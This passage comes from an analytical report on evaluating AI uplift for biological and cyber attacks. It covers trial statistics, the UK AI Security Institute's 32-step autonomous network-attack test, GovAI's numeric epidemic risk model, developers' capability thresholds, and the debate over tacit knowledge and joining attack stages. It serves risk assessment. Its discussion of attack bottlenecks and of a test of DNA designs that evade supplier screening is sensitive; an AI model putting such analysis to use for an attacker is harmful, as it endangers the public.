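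The problem is much worse when success is rarer. If a model raised the chance of completing a sequence from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, a trial would need almost 8,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Practical trials can therefore rule out very large effects on moderately difficult work, but they cannot directly measure a small rise in the chance of completing a very difficult sequence.

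The core sequence tested three tasks separately rather than end to end. Participants did not use the DNA they had assembled to make the virus, because the researchers supplied ready-made DNA for that task. Completing the sequence therefore did not show that the product of one task was good enough for the next. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result does not show how much later models would help.

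### A network attack that can run from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs the 32-step test of a whole attack on a simulated company network. An AI agent attempts the attack itself, so the test does not measure how much the agent would help a person. The agent must use what it finds or gains at one step to carry out the next, so the test also covers integration.

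Small differences at each step have large effects over a sequence this long. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, an agent that completed the attack in 3 runs out of 10 would succeed at each step about 96.3 per cent of the time, and one that completed it in 6 runs out of 10 would succeed about 98.4 per cent of the time. An evaluator testing single steps would need about 900 attempts by each agent to tell them apart reliably. An agent that succeeded at each step 90 per cent of the time would complete the whole attack only about 3 times in 100.

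Ten complete runs are also too few to compare the agents precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true completion rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with a rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. These ranges overlap so much that the second agent's better result could be luck.

The calculation also hides any bottleneck. An agent could complete 3 runs in 10 because it has a small chance of failing at every step, or because it always passes 31 steps and has a 30 per cent chance of passing the other. Fixing the weak step in the second case would raise the completion rate from 30 to 100 per cent, whereas fixing any single step in the first would hardly help. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to record where each run stopped.

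*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses results from this test as a proxy for the ability to carry out a long attack, not as a direct estimate of how often a real attack would succeed. The test starts from a fixed point of entry so that evaluators can compare agents. An agent that could never get into a network by itself might therefore still get a high score.

### Which stages evaluators test

Evaluators have tested knowledge about production far more often than the physical work of any stage. The table shows which parts of an attack the human trials covered. "Practice" means people did the work with harmless materials instead of describing it.

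| Part of the attack | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | OpenAI; the RAND plans | Not a physical stage |
| Acquisition | OpenAI; Amazon | Left out by Hong and colleagues, whose participants chose materials from a stocked inventory |
| Production | OpenAI; Amazon, except in its nuclear exercise | Hong and colleagues; small pilots of basic laboratory skills |
| Weaponization | OpenAI; Amazon's chemical and biological exercises | None of these trials |
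| Delivery | OpenAI; Amazon, except in its nuclear exercise | None of these trials |
| Joining the stages | Whole plans in the RAND and Amazon studies | None of these trials |

Time and money explain part of this pattern. Once a set of multiple-choice questions exists, a developer can run it on every new model in little time, whereas the trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks and paid its participants by the hour. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI developers in July 2025, it listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. But Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached the maximum score on most public multiple-choice tests. Once most models are near the maximum, such a test can no longer show whether a new model is more dangerous.

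Some stages are also much easier to simulate safely than others. Many production tasks, such as growing cells, have harmless versions in ordinary biology. Safe substitutes for weaponization or delivery are harder to find, because a realistic one could itself teach participants something dangerous. A realistic test of acquisition might require participants to deceive suppliers or break the law.

OpenAI did not publish its test tasks, a sensible precaution that makes it harder for outsiders to check what they covered. Brent and McKelvey recommend building future tests from a structured list of the tasks an attacker must complete, which would at least show which of those tasks the tests leave out.

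A computer-based test can cover some of the connections between steps without any physical work. One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 asked for DNA designs that were workable and could also get past the safety screening that DNA suppliers use. The models Anthropic tested could meet either requirement alone, but none produced a design that met both. Testing the two abilities separately would have made the models look more capable of the combined task than they were.

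## Turning stage results into risk estimates and thresholds

A trial can show that a model helps people with one stage of an attack, but a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know how much harm that help could cause. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method for estimating this, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adopts. For each scenario, the risk model has four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, how likely they are to complete each step, and how much damage a successful attack does. Analysts first estimate these for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if a model reached a given score on a chosen test, and analysts combine the estimates and their uncertainties into a total.

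The total is expected harm, the probability-weighted average of harm per year. Suppose 1,000 burglars each try two houses a year, get in one time in ten, and steal $5,000 each time they succeed. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If a new tool raises all four factors by 10 per cent, the expected loss rises by 46 per cent, to $1.46 million. A trial that measured only the burglars' success rate would show only a 10 per cent increase.

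The hardest step is estimating how a test score affects each factor, because the score alone doesn't determine the effect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to cyberattacks, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that these estimates came from both human experts and language models playing the part of experts. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a human panel estimated uplift for only one of the nine scenarios. Tests also become less useful as models improve. By July 2026, one of the two main tests in that work was no longer useful because the best models scored about 93 per cent.

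### The GovAI model of attacks by lone actors

The most detailed published attempt for biology is by Luca Righetti of GovAI. His model covers individuals, or groups of up to five, acting without direction from a terrorist organization or state, who try to start an epidemic (defined as at least 10,000 deaths) with an engineered virus. He divides potential attackers into biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM field, and everyone else.

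The table gives the six parameters. Where a cell has three values, they are for biologists, science graduates and others, in that order.

| Parameter | Meaning | Without AI | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors (A) | People with enough money to try | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same |
| Laboratory success (L) | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.05% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
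| Operational success (O) | Share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory | 65%; 26%; 26% | Same |
| Radicalization (R) | Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
| Escalation (E) | Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | Same |
| Damage (D) | Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Same |

The summary tables in GovAI's report label operational success as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but the main text defines it as the share who succeed. The arithmetic supports the main text. Treating the percentages as success rates gives about 98,000 people who could carry out an attack, close to the model's figure of 89,000, while treating them as failure rates gives about 232,000.

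Multiplying the first three parameters for the biologists gives 19,500 capable people. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would make about 0.006 attempts annually. Adding the other two groups brings the total to about 0.0077 attempts a year, or one every 130 years. A fifth of attempts would cause an epidemic, so the annual risk is about 0.15 per cent, which matches the model's result. Biologists account for roughly three-quarters of this risk, although science graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to one.

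#### Where the numbers come from

Righetti combined published studies, interviews, a survey of 46 experts and 22 highly rated forecasters, and comparisons with other activities. Some of these comparisons are loose, as those for the rate of attempts show. He judged two known cases over about 200 million person-years to be comparable, which gives 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Publicly listed attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested about 0.1. He used 0.03 for science graduates, which is between the two. Survey answers went as high as 100, which he thought unreasonable.

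The radicalization data also concern science graduates in general, whereas the model applies the rate only to those capable of an attack. This is correct only if ability doesn't affect whether someone tries. Righetti suspects it does, because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at, and he gave biologists a higher rate partly for this reason.

The laboratory success rate depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of the people who try for at least one month, 32 per cent would continue for three months and only 8 per cent for a year. AI help that leads to success only after a year would therefore benefit few attackers. To make a large difference, a model would have to help science graduates succeed within three to six months. The length of a trial matters because a result after eight weeks and a result after a year would apply to different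 numbers of attackers.

The chance of escalation is the hardest parameter for outsiders to check. Experts in the survey split into two camps, so Righetti gave their answers little weight and relied heavily on private conversations. He sensibly left out some details for security reasons, but readers therefore have to take the value largely on trust, even though it directly scales the final result.

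#### What changes in the AI scenario

The AI scenario starts from two hypothetical test results. In the first, a randomized trial shows that AI enables an additional 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory within three months. In the second, people with AI write attack plans that score an average of 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. The trials described in the previous section produced nothing close to either result, so the scenario describes a possible future model.

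With these changes, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The risk rises by a smaller factor than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely make attempts.

The increase comes partly from better laboratory skills and partly from more frequent attempts. Righetti doubled the rate of attempts among science graduates and others, reasoning that more people would try if they knew AI improved their chances. Calculated from the table, the risk in the AI scenario is about 0.68 per cent with the old rates of attempts and 1.13 per cent with the new ones. Almost half of the increase therefore comes from an assumption about motivation that neither test would measure.

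The two effects also multiply each other. In the GovAI model, raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 per cent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their rate of attempts to one per million leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both brings expected deaths to more than 100,000. An analyst who treats intent and capability as independent could therefore badly underestimate the risk, but linking them requires guessing how strong the link is.

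In another scenario, AI also helps to identify more dangerous viruses. The risk of an epidemic rises only slightly further, to 1.3 per cent a year, but expected deaths rise to 52,000, mainly because Righetti assumes each epidemic would kill four times as many people.

#### Medians, averages and ranges

The central results are medians, so under the model the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower. Adding or multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the combined result. GovAI's tables put the median annual chance of an attack at 0.35 per cent for biologists, 0.1 per cent for science graduates and 0.05 per cent for others. These add up to 0.5 per cent, but the median for all three groups together is 1 per cent. Multiplying that 1 per cent by the 20 per cent chance of escalation gives 0.2 per cent, rather than the reported median of 0.15 per cent.

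A median risk estimate can differ from the result of combining the median inputs without being a mistake. Suppose two unknown quantities are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9. Both have a median of 2, so multiplying or adding the medians gives 4. But among the nine equally likely pairs, the median product is 9 and the median sum is 10. This happens because the values are unevenly spaced, with 9 much further above 2 than 1 is below it. If the values were 1, 2 and 4, the median product would be 4, the same as the product of the medians, but the median sum would still be 5. To avoid this problem, Righetti used Monte Carlo simulation, as the Department of Homeland Security's assessment did. This method repeatedly draws values from the inputs' ranges.

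A median also understates the average when a few possible values are very high. The 90 per cent interval for deaths without AI runs from 146 to 35,000 a year. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a log scale, so that four times the median is as likely as a quarter of it, the average is about 8,000, or four times the median. The same holds in the AI scenario. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, but someone weighing the cost of safeguards against average losses should use a figure several times higher.

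The interval for the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without AI and 0.15 to about 13 per cent with it. The two calculations share most of their unknowns. If attempts are more common than Righetti thinks, for example, both risks are higher. The overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. Provided that its assumptions about AI's effects are right, the model gives a firmer estimate of how much AI would multiply the risk than of the risk itself.

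#### The reviewers' estimates

Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters made their own estimates, and could depart from the model's output if they thought it had missed something. Their median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic was 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent with it. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti notes that some reviewers gave ranges for the same parameter that did not overlap.

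The similar medians are only modest support for the model, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and may have anchored on his figures. The six experts' estimates also show that medians can mislead. Their median estimate of the risk of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. The middle answer to each question may have come from a different person, so the medians need not be consistent with each other.

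### A figure for cyberattacks but none for biology

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* attempts similar calculations to find a minimum threshold that could apply to every developer. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides that cost among ten types of attack.

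One of the ten attack types is ransomware against large companies, with 50,000 attempts a year and $4 million of harm per success. The paper assumes that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add 10 per cent more attempts, or 5,000 a year, if anyone could use it. Of these, 60 per cent would succeed, adding $12 billion of harm a year. All ten types together would add $67.9 billion a year.

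This method counts only the harm from additional attempts. If existing attackers also used the model and their success rate rose from 50 to 60 per cent, the added harm from this one type would be $32 billion. But the method also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. By the paper's estimate, the total would fall to $30.7 billion if defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from the less sophisticated attacks.

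The 60 per cent figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step test, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 runs. Multiplying expert estimates for the separate phases should give the same probability, but it gives only 8.4 per cent. This is partly because the test starts with the agent already inside the network. Leaving out the phase of gaining access raises the product to about 14 per cent, still less than a quarter of the test result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does not resolve the discrepancy. Using 8.4 per cent would reduce the total only to about $52 billion, because most of the estimated harm comes from simple, high-volume attacks such as phishing, which the test doesn't cover.

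The proposed threshold would require a developer to add safeguards once its model had completed the whole test at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the number of runs and the computing budget fixed in advance. It doesn't depend on any of these dollar figures. The paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but under the method it specifies, a single success is always enough. The rule is easy to check, though it would treat one success in ten runs the same as one in a thousand.

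For biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives no estimate of harm and no usable threshold. Cyber analysts can compare their assumptions with records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how often people try, how often they succeed or how much harm results. The paper also found no biological test that covers the whole attack, has support from several organizations and still leaves room for models to improve. No published expert estimates of AI uplift at each stage meet the paper's standards.

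The paper describes what a biological threshold might look like once that evidence exists. Safeguards would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift ratios exceeded a set level, such as a doubling of the chance of completing the attack. The uplift would have to be at the bottleneck stages, not just at the stages where models already do well. Because the threshold uses the 90th percentile, greater uncertainty makes it easier to cross, even if the median stays the same. That is reasonable as a precaution, but a developer could fall below the threshold by narrowing the estimates without making its model any safer.

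GovAI and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* had much the same evidence but reached different conclusions about whether to publish a number, largely because the number would serve different purposes. Righetti estimated what would follow from a specified test result in one scenario. A common threshold has to determine whether a real model needs safeguards, and the developer may dispute the result.

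### What the developers' thresholds refer to

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The table paraphrases the biological and chemical thresholds that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* collected from developers' policies, with determinations up to April 2026.

| Threshold | Who gets help, and with what | Part of the attack | Determination |
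|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds; making or obtaining and deploying weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Whole attack | Provisionally crossed by Claude Opus 4 in May 2025; maintained for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Stronger actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support; the same steps, with potential damage far beyond COVID-19 | Whole attack | Not crossed by Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview |
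| OpenAI High | Novices; creating known threats | Several stages, ending with creation | GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 treated as High |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert developing a highly dangerous new threat, or a model completing the engineering or synthesis cycle alone | Design or production | OpenAI presented its GPT-5.5 tests as ruling it out |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources; uplift that adds severe expected harm | Whole attack, including its consequences | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 |

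Some models could meet one of the lower thresholds but not another, even though the thresholds look similar. Suppose a model makes production much easier for novices, but nearly all of them still fail at weaponization. The model could meet OpenAI's High threshold, which mentions only creating a threat. It might not meet Anthropic's CB-1, which also mentions deployment, and it would add little expected harm, which is what Google DeepMind's threshold refers to. A model that helped only with delivery could add a lot of expected harm without meeting OpenAI's definition.

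Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, which makes it the closest to a full risk model. Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack and how capable they are, so testing the AI model alone cannot show whether it has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds refer to the help a model gives, so they need fewer assumptions about attackers' intentions.

OpenAI is also unusually specific about the baseline for its High threshold, which is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A new model could therefore qualify as High even if it gave no more help than models already on the market. The fixed baseline keeps the standard from rising each time a more capable model comes out, but it doesn't measure how much the latest release adds to the risk.

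None of the companies relied on a calculation like GovAI's when deciding to treat a model as having crossed a threshold. Anthropic described its finding for CB-1 as precautionary, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High while stating that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. Both companies applied their thresholds because they could not rule out that the models met them. A crossed threshold therefore doesn't prove that a model has provided the help described, and companies may require different amounts of evidence before ruling that out.

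According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic said in its system card for Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that many models already give significant help of the kind described in CB-2 if the text is read literally. Anthropic did not think this reading matched the risk it was trying to address, and said it would probably revise the text. Its current policy calls for a compelling argument about the risk and doesn't specify in advance which test results would be decisive. This allows for judgement about the whole attack, but outsiders cannot easily check the decision.

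Anthropic has used numerical cut-offs in some tests. In its expert trials, the preset cut-off was a doubling of scores on laboratory protocols. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that these differences may be noise.

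The effect of even a reliable doubling on total risk would depend on whose success doubled. In the GovAI model, doubling science graduates' laboratory success from 1 to 2 per cent raises the total risk by about a fifth. Doubling the biologists' success raises it by about three-quarters, because they account for most of the risk without AI. Both increases are calculated for a doubled chance of success, which does not follow from a doubled score on a protocol.

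The thresholds also leave out smaller attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that SB-53, a California law on advanced AI, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths as catastrophic, which is far below the scale the companies' thresholds are meant for. GovAI's model excludes any attack that kills fewer than 10,000 people. An AI model could therefore increase the risk that the law covers without raising GovAI's estimate or crossing a company's threshold.

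### The case for and against numerical estimates

The best argument for a numerical model is that it makes the assumptions explicit, as Bunn said of his model of nuclear terrorism. Two experts may both call an attack "unlikely" without noticing that the first means a 0.1% chance and the second means 10%. With a model, they can see whether they disagree about laboratory skill, intent or the chance of an epidemic. Numbers also help governments and developers respond in proportion to the risk. Righetti concludes that the risk in his AI scenario would justify targeted safeguards, but cautions that it has to compete for attention with natural pandemics and other public health threats.

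The argument against numerical estimates is that they can look more reliable than they are. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that quantitative estimates are not always feasible or appropriate, partly because the science of measuring AI is still immature. As an alternative, it describes the UK's National Risk Register, which sorts threats into broad categories of likelihood and impact. Broad categories discourage people from reading too much into small differences. But assigning a threat to a category still requires a rough estimate of its probability, and the reasoning may be harder to see.

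It will take a long time to correct a wrong estimate from experience. If the true risk of an epidemic of this kind is 0.15 per cent a year, the chance of 20 years without one is 97 per cent. If the risk is seven times as large, at 1.05 per cent a year, the chance is still 81 per cent, so 20 years without one would barely help to tell the two risks apart.

Numerical models are therefore more useful for comparing assumptions and deciding what to measure next than for setting an exact threshold. More trials could narrow the range for laboratory success, but they cannot show how many people would attempt an attack. Righetti expects uncertainty about the number of attempts to be harder to reduce, and suggests that government agencies with private information on foiled or abandoned plots may be better placed to reduce it.

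## Tacit knowledge and the work of joining stages

GovAI's model has one parameter for success in the laboratory and another for the obstacles outside it, but no separate one for integration, the work of joining the stages. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, regards integration and tacit knowledge as the two main barriers to a biological weapon. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. She makes this case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. "De-skilling" is the idea that new technology removes the need for expertise. Analysts have made this claim about successive technologies since the 1980s, and she thinks they are now repeating it about AI.

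### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument

The argument assumes that written instructions leave out part of what their writers know. A protocol records only what someone could put into words, and its users must then adapt it to their own equipment, supplies and staff. In Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from physics. Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of sapphire's quality that Western scientists suspected them of making up the results. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts the trick, which was how he greased a thread. Even after watching him, the British needed about a year to match his results.

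Her next premise is that no single person has all the necessary skill. Some of it is personal, and people may not know they have it. Some is communal: a team has it collectively and largely loses it when the members separate. The rest lies in an organization's working habits. After the Soviet collapse, the United States paid former weapons scientists to stay at their institutes so they would not take their skills abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first thought this sensible, but later concluded that at some institutes it preserved the teams whose communal knowledge was most dangerous.

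She also argues that each stage needs its own expertise and that civilian expertise transfers poorly. One Soviet institute, founded in the 1970s with leading virologists, took about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced weapons scientists. When she asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, they first said it would be easy. She then asked them to go through the stages one at a time, and they changed their minds as they listed the skills each stage required. This suggests that even experts overlook hurdles when they think about an attack as a whole. But the exercise could also have made them too sceptical, because it prompted them to look for obstacles rather than ways around them.

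The last premise is that a programme can fail at the joins between stages even when each stage works on its own. Its managers have to keep skills, supplies and equipment aligned for years, and a failure in one place can ruin work elsewhere. Export controls make this harder even when they do not stop a purchase, because a programme that has to buy from many suppliers may end up with equipment that does not fit together. Managers who fear discovery also limit what each person knows, so someone with a problem may never find the colleague who has already solved it, and they tend to appoint people for loyalty instead of competence.

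Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that assessments of the early stages overstate the threat. Her premises support this conclusion better for the absolute risk than for AI's relative effect, because the difficulty of joining stages does not by itself reduce the relative effect. That effect is smaller only if the people who need a model's help in the early stages are also worse than others at the later work. Her premises make this likely, since people who lack one kind of skill often lack the others.

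### The transfer to Stepnogorsk

Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed it, and a separate facility at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had to produce it. The designers sent extensive protocols and samples, but the staff at Stepnogorsk could not make the weapon from them. They needed five years to achieve production, and they learned what they were missing only when a team from the Russian institute came to work alongside them.

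Even then, adapting the protocol to the new site's infrastructure, staff and environment took three additional years of experiments and tests, though it is unclear from the article whether these were part of the five. The finished weapon differed from the one the institute had designed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that another facility likewise could not produce the Soviet smallpox weapon until its designers were on site.

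Much of the difficulty lay in the transfer from the institute to the organization responsible for production. In a stage list, research would appear complete once the institute finished its design, and the difficulty would appear to belong to production. The documents were easy to send across the border, but the production organization lacked the designers' skill until the designers themselves arrived.

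This join was slow, but the transfer eventually worked. The Soviet government could wait and could order the designers to travel. A small group working from published research can't do either as easily. Righetti estimates that few attackers would keep trying for a year, so a join that took that long would stop most of them, even if they could eventually have solved the problem.

Stepnogorsk cannot show how long a well-run programme would have taken. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. In it, Alexander Montgomery points out that the Soviet programme had so many problems that its failure to produce genetically engineered weapons is a poor test of whether genetic engineering could help. Some of the five years at Stepnogorsk may likewise reflect Soviet management more than the difficulty of the task.

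### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

Aum Shinrikyo, the religious group behind the 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo, also tried to develop biological weapons but failed before it reached weaponization. The group spent about $10 million over six years, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book. Her 2012 article, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that work organization, management and social environment constrained Aum in the same ways as they did much larger programmes. For example, the group lost tacit knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

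The group's staff also knew little of the relevant biology. In the interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the head of the programme may have had some biological training, but not in a field that would have helped. It is therefore hard to tell how much poor organization, secrecy, inexperience and the unpredictability of living organisms each contributed to the failure.

Jacques Hymans, another reviewer, questions the organizational explanation. The book says that Aum, Iraq and South Africa all failed after adopting a management style similar to the Soviet Union's, yet the Soviet Union did produce weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that no single factor decides the outcome, and that some Soviet directors worked around the system. Her reply is plausible but hard to test, because her framework has eight factors (three inside a programme and five outside it) and five programmes are too few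 to separate their effects.

The nerve gas attack complicates the explanation further, because poor management and secrecy evidently did not stop Aum from carrying it out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such handicaps do more damage in biology, where knowledge is the main constraint.

How much an AI model could have helped Aum depends on why the group failed. A capable model might have supplied some of the missing knowledge if that was the main problem, but it would have helped much less if the group failed because members hid problems from one another and leaders promoted people for loyalty. Her interviewer pointed out that a future group might have better managers.

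### Why tests of single stages miss integration

Suppose one student repairs a lawnmower engine, a second builds the frame and a third sharpens the blade. Each passes a test of their own task, but the mower cannot cut grass because the blade does not fit the engine's shaft. The three tests were accurate, but none checked whether the parts fit together.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that Libya and Iraq both obtained centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so outside analysts assumed that both countries could enrich it. She says the machines were later found still in their delivery crates, because neither country had people who could use them or make the missing parts. An analyst using a stage list would have marked equipment acquisition as complete.

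Leaving out the joins between stages can greatly change the result of a chain model. If an attacker has a 0.8 chance of success at each of five stages, the overall chance is about 33 per cent. If each of the four joins between those stages also has a 0.5 chance of success, the overall chance falls to about 2 per cent. An analyst can avoid this error without adding stages by defining success at each stage as a result that the next stage can use. But test results rarely meet that definition, because evaluators usually give all participants the same standard materials at the start of each task, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial.

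Integration is better treated as a category that runs across every stage, as Ackerman and colleagues treat operational security. Adding it as a sixth stage would not solve the problem, because the work goes on throughout and involves more than neighbouring stages. A change in the delivery plan might force changes in production, or even in the choice of weapon. Only four of the ten possible pairs among five stages are neighbours.

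Even the order of steps within a single task is hard to assess. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), Persaud, Lee and colleagues asked a language model for step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures and used software to grade the answers. The model could provide relevant instructions, but the researchers listed the sequence of steps as one of the unsolved problems in designing the grading rubric.

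### Brent and McKelvey's reply

Brent and McKelvey argue that tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier than safety assessments suppose. They define it as knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. They break the skill behind a technical project into separate capabilities called "elements of success" and argue that language models can describe these in words. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, their argument implies that tacit knowledge is no longer tacit once someone can express it.

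Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb without formal scientific training. He learned from material on the internet, dealt with unexpected problems, and took the project from first idea to use. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory work needed to handle animal viruses. The case directly challenges the claim that a weapon requires knowledge only a team can have. Someone working alone still has to join the stages, but never has to pass the work to anyone else.

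But one success does not show how often such attempts succeed, and this case is well known because the attack happened. Explosives also lack the feature that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers most important in biology, which is that living organisms change and respond to their surroundings. A chemical procedure could have more steps than a biological one and still be more predictable.

Brent and McKelvey also talked with three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the models' guidance accurate. This is evidence against the view that the necessary information cannot be put into words. It does not show that a novice could follow the guidance. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with models did not complete the core sequence more often than novices without them.

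Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this approach defines tacit knowledge too narrowly. She accepts that people can put some of it into words, especially when they work side by side, but says that the unconscious skills of individuals and the shared knowledge of teams remain tacit. She agrees with Brent and McKelvey that language can convey part of the skill, but disagrees with them about how much of the rest an attacker needs.

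Tacit skills vary in how long they take to learn. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a manual, but most people learn in a few days by practising. The sapphire measurements took about a year. Showing that a skill is tacit therefore doesn't show that it is a serious barrier, especially if a model can tell learners what went wrong after each attempt.

Brent and McKelvey accept that some barriers remain. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism* quotes an article they wrote with Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, in which they acknowledge that some people cannot get access to the right laboratories. They believe that technology is removing these barriers too.

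### Troubleshooting

Language models might come closest to replacing an experienced colleague in troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment failed. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, treats troubleshooting as a kind of tacit knowledge that written questions can measure. It also responds to the objection that the real bottleneck is something else, such as getting equipment. It argues that automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck, that knowledge can sometimes help people get around it, and that knowing about more dangerous threats can raise the expected harm even if the bottleneck remains.

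Models score well on such questions, as Claude Opus 4 did in its virology test. At a January 2026 meeting on AI and biology, several of the experts also told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that language models can make it easier for more people to acquire knowledge and solve problems.

A written troubleshooting question describes the symptoms of the failure. In a laboratory, the person has to notice the symptoms, decide which ones matter and describe them to the model. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people without enough initial skill cannot tell whether the model's advice is right, and points to experiments in which AI-generated instructions contained critical errors. When an attempt fails, a novice may not know whether to blame the advice or their own technique. Novices can still find errors by trying the advice, but their lack of expertise makes this slower and uses up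 more materials.

Her interviewer asked whether she would worry about a machine that could determine from the look of cells in a dish whether they were healthy. She doubted that a machine could capture that kind of knowledge. Researchers can now test this, because current models can interpret photographs. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, writing for Centrum Balticum, sees a similar limit for governments that use AI to detect weapons programmes. She says that AI systems work with data that people can quantify or codify, and so cannot assess the tacit side of weapons work.

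### Could a model help with the joins?

A model that helps at every stage might also help connect them. Someone who uses it throughout could ask whether an early decision will cause problems later, a question that would otherwise take specialists from several fields to answer. The model could do some of the coordination that a team does through its communal knowledge.

Stage-by-stage tests could underestimate uplift if a model also helps an attacker join the stages. Suppose a model makes success 1.1 times as likely at each of five stages and each of the four joins between them. The attacker becomes about 2.4 times as likely to complete the attack, but an analyst who counted only the stages would calculate 1.6 times. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's criticism of such tests is therefore not always reassuring, because tests that leave out the joins can miss a model's help there as well as an attacker's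 difficulties.

The evidence that models can join stages is mixed. AI agents have carried results from one step to the next in the 32-step network attack, where they can read the results directly and retry immediately. In physical work, however, a model depends on what the user notices and reports. Claude Opus 4 also failed to combine the two requirements in its DNA design test, even though the test was entirely on a computer.

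New tools also create new joins. George Mason University (2024) summarizes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that new technologies, including AI, require new expertise to solve the problems they cause. A tool's net effect is therefore hard to judge from its performance at one task, though it may still help overall. Automated lab equipment sometimes goes wrong, for example, but biologists keep using it because it saves them more work than it creates.

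### Are state programmes a fair guide to small groups?

Most of the evidence about integration comes from governments that wanted reliable weapons in quantity, but a programme can fall short of military requirements and still be very dangerous. Hymans argued that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book never defined success precisely. He noted that in 1979, years before the Soviet programme had what the book calls a weapon, an accidental release of anthrax from a facility at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city.

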